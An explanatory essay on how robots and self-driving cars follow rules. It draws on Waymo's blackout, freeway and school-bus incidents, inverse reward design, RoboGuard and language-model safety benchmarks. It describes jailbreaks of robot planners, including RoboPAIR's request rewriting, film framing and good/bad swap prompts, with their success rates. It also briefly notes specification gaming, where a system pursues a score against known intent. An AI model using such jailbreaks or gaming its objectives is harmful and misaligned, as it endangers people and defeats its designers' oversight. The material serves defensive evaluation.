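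The cars had a suitable rule, which was to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm its choice before it crossed. During the blackout, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and it says they had worked well in smaller outages.

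An example with invented numbers shows why success in small outages was little guide to a large one. Suppose ten people answer the requests and each answer takes a minute, so they can handle ten requests a minute:

- On an ordinary day, two requests arrive each minute. Somebody is almost always free, and the cars hardly wait.
- In a small outage, eight arrive each minute. The staff are busy, but they keep up.
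- In a large outage, 15 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes.

Requests nearly double from the second case to the third, but waiting times go from short to unmanageable. The queue would eventually stop growing because waiting cars send no further requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

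A company can manage with few staff if its cars run into trouble at different times for unrelated reasons, but a blackout gives many cars the same problem at once. Cars stopped while waiting for help can then create traffic jams, where more cars may need help.

The order in which staff help the cars also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some of the taxis were blocking others. Answering a request from the car at the back achieves nothing until somebody moves the one in front. Smith also considered whether the outage had cut the cars' wireless links, or whether the cars had rejected suggestions that people sent them. Waymo's later account points to the backlog instead, but omits the number of requests, the length of the delays and the number of cars that got stuck.

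Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like a failure of management, not of the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of taxis blocking the roads.

The same fault could affect the rescue robot, whose rules require it to call the operator within a minute if it detects an explosion risk. Suppose an earthquake breaks a gas main and 20 robots detect gas within minutes. Each robot obeys its rule by calling, whether or not anyone answers, so checking one robot against its specification would reveal no fault. Designers would have to test the whole group together with the people who answer the calls.

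They would also have to decide where a robot should wait. Smith has proposed a minimum standard for the state an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue, because a car that stops in a traffic lane is not safe. In a collapsed building, a robot that stops in the only clear corridor may block people trying to get out. A better fallback would set a time limit for the operator's answer and then send the robot somewhere out of the way.

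Waymo chose to reduce the number of checks by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but the checks were there to catch mistakes, so with fewer checks the cars need to make fewer mistakes. The cars also need to receive the information, and an earthquake could cut off communications along with the power.

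### Cars in closed freeway lanes

In the blackout, Waymo's cars often stopped when they should have kept going, but on freeways some failed to stop when they should have. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that three of them entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

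These were not the first such incidents. Waymo had already recalled its cars in June, which for a driverless taxi usually means changing the software. Its report for that recall, published by the US road safety regulator as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers the entries in April and May. Press accounts of a second recall, in November, supply the later figures:

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What happened |
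|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed |

A car could enter a closure because it has no suitable rule, because its map doesn't include the closure, or because it doesn't recognise the signs and cones. According to the June report, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. They therefore seem to have had a rule about construction zones, but it ranked too low or they did not detect that it applied.

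Missing map information may have contributed to what happened in Phoenix. The closures there were planned in advance, so a car with up-to-date information could have avoided the ramp even if it failed to recognise the sign. Waymo's remedy included identifying planned closures better, although its report does not list missing information as a cause.

For the autumn entries, the recall document describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Perception was therefore at least part of the cause, but the cars may also have given the closure too little priority.

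These two causes can be hard to tell apart from the vehicle's behavior alone. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 100 to entering a closed lane and 20 to braking sharply near another vehicle. If it estimates only a 10% chance that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering is 10, less than the 20 for braking, so it enters. A planner that was certain of the closure but assigned it a penalty of only 10 would also enter. Engineers would fix the first planner by improving its detector and the second by raising the penalty, but they need the software's internal records to tell which problem they have. This example may not match how Waymo's planner works.

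The June update addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down if they detected that they might already be in a construction zone, which makes an entry less dangerous but does not prevent it. This duty applies after a breach, like the order to keep to the marked path after entering a forbidden area.

By the end of June, every car had the new software, but the entries resumed in October. Waymo made a further update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into a closure three days later. At the end of November, the company was still working on a remedy and keeping its driverless cars off freeways, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries. The 24 entries show that the first repair was inadequate, but they do not give a failure rate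 without a count of the closures that the cars avoided.

On the same day in November, Waymo filed another recall concerning police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. The rescue robot's smoke test poses the same problem, because a person disappears from view after the robot has detected them.

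### The exception for school buses

An earlier Waymo recall shows more clearly how changing one part of a system can make two existing rules conflict. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo also submitted, the cars already had a rule for this before the trouble started, as well as features to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

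In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while the bus was still showing its lights or stop arm, because the software classified the cars as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and reported no collisions.

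The fault is easy to overlook when checking written rules. A bus that is letting children off is not trying to go anywhere, so a designer might reasonably assume that nothing could be in its way. The new predictions made that assumption false, although nobody had changed either rule. The same could happen to a rescue robot if an update to its victim detector triggered the exception for saving a life more often. Designers would therefore need to repeat their tests after changing either the robot's perception or its rules.

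Waymo changed its software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. The change reached all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, so the priority between the two rules may not have been the only cause.

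## Can a robot be made to act on the purpose of a rule?

Waymo could change its software after its cars went wrong, but a rescue robot may get only one attempt. It would help if the robot could infer a rule's purpose and so recognise a case its designers had not foreseen. Researchers have tried to achieve this with probability theory and, more recently, language models.

### Treating an objective as evidence

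Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the objective that designers write down as evidence of what the designers want. It is good evidence only about the situations the designers had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer expects only dirt and grass, but the robot later comes to lava. The objective includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

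The method describes each route by its features f, such as the number of steps, squares of grass and squares of lava. An objective gives each feature a weight, and the route's score, w·f, is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights w. From the objective Alice wrote, the robot estimates how likely it is that she really wanted some other set of weights:

P(w | stated objective) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·f) / Z(w)

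- P(w) is how plausible the weights w were before Alice wrote anything.
- f is the average features of the routes the robot would take if it followed her stated objective in the world she was imagining.
- β is how good a designer the robot assumes she is.
- Z(w) adds up the same exponential term for every objective she could have written, so that w gains only if her choice serves it better than the alternatives would.

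The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Alice imagines a world without lava, so f contains no lava whichever objective she writes, and the weight on lava cancels out. Her objective therefore gives the robot no information about lava, even though it seems to treat lava as harmless.

The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose each step costs one point, and the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely:

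| Route | Score if lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, with 2 squares of lava | −24 | −4 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
| 10 steps around the lava | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Like the literal robot, a robot that maximised the average would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava.

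They tested this on simulated maps. The test maps were 5% lava, while the maps used to design the objective had none. The cautious robot avoided lava much better than a literal one, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could label lava as a target. A rescue robot's victim detector also sorts everything into a few known categories, which can hide the unfamiliar features that the method needs to detect.

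### What caution costs a victim

In the flooded plant, the unfamiliar thing may be a person. Suppose the designers thought only of the named worker, and reaching a second person would take six extra steps. The robot treats both 100 points and zero as possible values the designers would place on reaching that person, and it plans for the worst case. If the value is zero, the detour loses six points, so the robot drives past. It does so even if 100 points is by far the likelier value, because worst-case planning ignores how likely each value is.

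Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The worst case also depends on what the robot compares its options with. If it compares them with staying where it is, it tends not to move when very uncertain. Staying put is sensible beside lava, but during a rescue someone may drown while the robot waits.

They expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develops the approach as an "active" method, meaning that the system chooses what to ask. It also describes a less extreme form of caution, in which the robot prefers actions whose value varies little between the plausible objectives. Such a robot would still be less inclined to take a detour that might be worth either 100 points or nothing.

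Asking people questions helps only if they can answer them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that designers could specify their preferences given enough time, but are uncertain which specification is right when they have almost none. A crew briefing a robot at a disaster is usually in that position.

If every objective the robot considered plausible put a high value on life, it would rescue the second person without asking. P(w) can express this knowledge, but somebody has to supply it. Language models have learned a great deal of such knowledge from human writing, which makes them attractive as interpreters of rules.

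### From an English rule to constraints on a map

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that in 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English. A language model can now take an English rule as input, but it is still hard to make sure that the robot acts on a sensible reading of it.

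RoboGuard, a system that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built for this purpose, separates interpreting a rule from enforcing it:

1. Before the mission, designers give a language model the rules in English and a list of the robot's possible actions.
2. During the mission, the robot builds a map of regions and objects and passes it to the model.
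3. The model works through the rules step by step and writes constraints for that map. "Stay away from hazardous areas" might become `G(!goto(construction_area_1))`, where G means "always" and ! means "not".
4. A separate language model plans how to carry out the user's request. Ordinary software checks the plan against the constraints and overrides it if it breaks one.

RoboGuard's constraints change with the robot's map. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while its map contained nobody, then blocked the collision once a person appeared on the map. Unlike a fixed marking, a ban that updates this way could still apply when a leaking chemical spreads into the next corridor, but only if the robot's map showed the chemical.

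For the main tests, Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. They then tried to obtain seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including entering a keep-out zone, with ten wordings of each in three simulated settings. Some of the prompts came from RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a request until the robot's planner accepts it. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

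| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request presented as part of a film | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard blocked none of the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests that RoboPAIR had rewritten, but even if those 35 trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be about 8%.

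Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the enforcing software always satisfies the constraints it receives, but the proof cannot show that those constraints are correct. The remaining failures therefore come from constraints that the model got wrong or left out, for example because it did not recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in one setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

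A constraint can also miss a rule's purpose in a way that is easy to overlook. For rules against obstructing a place, the constraint suggested in the model's instructions is that a robot that goes there must eventually leave. A robot could satisfy this constraint and still block a fire exit for an hour.

Another simulation used disaster-response rules that required the robot to avoid hazardous areas and not obstruct first responders. RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, and the robot could still do tasks such as triaging the people in the building. But the rules had no exception for a victim inside a hazardous area. The result is therefore good evidence that RoboGuard can keep a robot out of such areas, but not that it would let one in for the right reason, such as to help a victim.

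### Testing the judgement of language models

People need to know how well a model judges before they let it decide on such exceptions. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used a language model to recall decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to generate alternatives to each decision. Three people labelled 264 of the possible answers, to 51 questions, as desirable or undesirable. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

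The fictional machines' decisions matched the human labels 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the labels 79.4% of the time by itself and up to 95.8% with a "constitution", a list of English rules added to its prompt. The highest-scoring constitution was a version of Asimov's Three Laws that a language model had amended once.

This test was fairly easy, because few people need a rule to reject a nuclear strike on humanity and the model had already been trained on the stories. The improvement may also come partly from a change in the question. The model was asked whether an answer was desirable when it had no constitution, but only whether the answer broke the rules when it had one.

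The paper nevertheless argues that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misunderstand an order so badly that it turns the world into paperclips. That may be right, but specification gaming doesn't require misunderstanding, because a system can recognise what people want and still pursue a higher score instead.

The ASIMOV benchmark, from Google DeepMind, is closer to a robot's work. It uses hospital injury reports and pictures of homes and offices that an image generator has edited to add hazards, as well as dilemmas. The model has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with people. The researchers also ran a hostile version, in which they told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

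| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two rules based on a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3% averages the two scores in the last row. In normal use, the model scored only about four percentage points higher with those 128 rules than with no constitution. The rules helped most when the test turned the model's own values against it.

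The two short rules did slightly better in normal use and much worse in the hostile version. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a general rule relies on the model's own idea of what is good, while a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" does not. This is evidence that giving a robot purposes works well when people can trust its model, and that detailed rules give more protection when they can't. But the 128 rules had grown to about 300,000 characters, which is too long for a crew to review before a mission.

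A language model amends a rule by imagining a case in which the rule fails, adding wording to cover it, and repeating. Read strictly, Asimov's First Law forbids life-saving surgery because the surgeon injures the patient, which is the same problem as in Schauer's example of the surgeon in Bologna. One amendment therefore changed the law's aim to minimising harm. But as the table shows, ten rounds of amendment lowered the score of the Three Laws in both versions of the test, so automatically written exceptions also need testing.

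Models do less well when they have to apply a rule to what a camera shows. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested this with ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects it could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging how an action would change the danger was 74%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which date from September 2025. Training on 200 examples brought one model's violation rate below that of every other model tested.

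Work from late 2026 describes harder tests. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that yes-or-no tests of rule-following do not adequately assess whether a model understands a hazard. In their benchmark of 1,092 single-moment tasks and 540 longer ones, a model must identify the risk and propose a workable way to handle it. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes a test based in scientific laboratories, where general-purpose models' safety performance fell by an average of 32.0% in high-risk work such as handling chemicals. Rescue work in a flooded chemical plant is at least as far from everyday experience as laboratory work.

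### Asking before acting

A robot that is unsure what an order means can ask, but a question can also mislead people. If someone tells a robot to punch "the student" and it asks which one, it appears willing to punch somebody. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, designed a robot that first simulates every possible meaning of an ambiguous order and discards those that are forbidden or impossible. What it does next depends on how many remain:

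- If there are several, it asks which of them the person meant.
- If there is one, it announces that it is assuming this meaning, explains why it rejected the others, and starts work.
- If there are none, it refuses and gives its reasons.

In an experiment, 80 people watched a video in which a man asks a robot to steal a cash box. In one version the robot asks whether he means the green or the red box, and in the other it refuses to steal either. People who saw the refusal rated the robot as more intelligent and its response as more appropriate. They were also less inclined to think it permissible for the robot to steal the box, so a robot's badly chosen question may affect people's own moral judgement.

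Suppose the crew at the flooded plant orders this robot to "bring out the person", and it detects one person in the corridor and another in the marked area. Bringing out the person in the marked area would require a forbidden action, so the robot would go to the person in the corridor without asking. It would at least announce that it had rejected the other meaning, so the crew would learn that there was a second person. Jackson and Williams suggest that a robot should wait for confirmation where a wrong assumption could do great harm. In a rescue, waiting can also do harm, and operators may have more requests than they can answer, as happened during San Francisco's blackout.

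### Purpose or letter

If the crew doesn't answer, a robot that follows its orders literally will leave the person in the marked area. This is the main argument for letting it act on the purpose of its orders. The objections are that it may guess the purpose wrongly, that its guesses are hard to verify, and that people can persuade it to change its decision.

Wrong guesses can happen in everyday tasks. In a live test of a DeepMind constitution, the model correctly flagged using a knife on a hand, but another time it flagged cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. A rescue robot that made the same mistake with a door might fail to reach the person behind it.

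Verification is harder because a language model's reading of a rule can depend on any detail of the scene. A program can check every combination of a few written conditions, but designers can test only a sample of the scenes a model might have to interpret. A larger sample gives them more reason to trust the model.

RoboPAIR's 92.3% success rate against an unguarded planner shows how easily people can manipulate a model. An exception for saving lives would be an obvious target, since an attacker would only have to claim that someone was trapped inside. RoboGuard reduces this risk by never showing the user's request to the model that interprets the rules. The same separation could protect a rescue exception if the robot relied on its own sensors to decide whether anyone was there. An intruder would then have to set up something like the heated dummy, which is harder than lying.

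### Fixed limits around an interpreter

These objections are reasons to limit what an interpreter can decide, and several designs do so with a separate check. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a protected module that compares every command with the constitution before the robot carries it out. They have not built the whole system, but they tested the check on seven harmful driving commands that RoboPAIR obtained from another model. The check caught all seven with the best constitutions and five with a four-law version of Asimov's rules.

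The check can also consist of fixed rules. De Sanctis and colleagues built a system to enforce ethical rules while a robot runs. One program turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising", and another determines which obligations follow. These obligations override the robot's plans. People can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. In 750 simulated cases, the system always selected the obligation that the rules required, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds.

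That is fast enough for a slow robot in a ruined building, but in the test the robot was given the conditions directly and never had to perceive them. The rules also ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. The crew at the German chemical plant could not set up Wi-Fi in time, so a rescue robot would have to carry its rules on board. De Sanctis and colleagues warn that enforcement cannot help where the rule set is incomplete.

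In the flooded plant, a fixed rule could bar the robot from entering whenever the gas reading is above a set limit, regardless of any interpretation. Below that limit, a language model could judge whether a shape in the water is a person and whether the reason for the marking still applies, and ordinary software would enforce the result. A mistake by the model could still send the robot into the area for a drifting barrel or leave someone behind, but it could not send the robot into gas that the sensor had measured above the limit.

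RoboGuard's results suggest that the part of such a design that enforces rules would work. The part that interprets them would need a different test, in which some forbidden areas contain victims and others contain decoys, and the robot is scored on how many people it leaves behind as well as how many bans it breaks.
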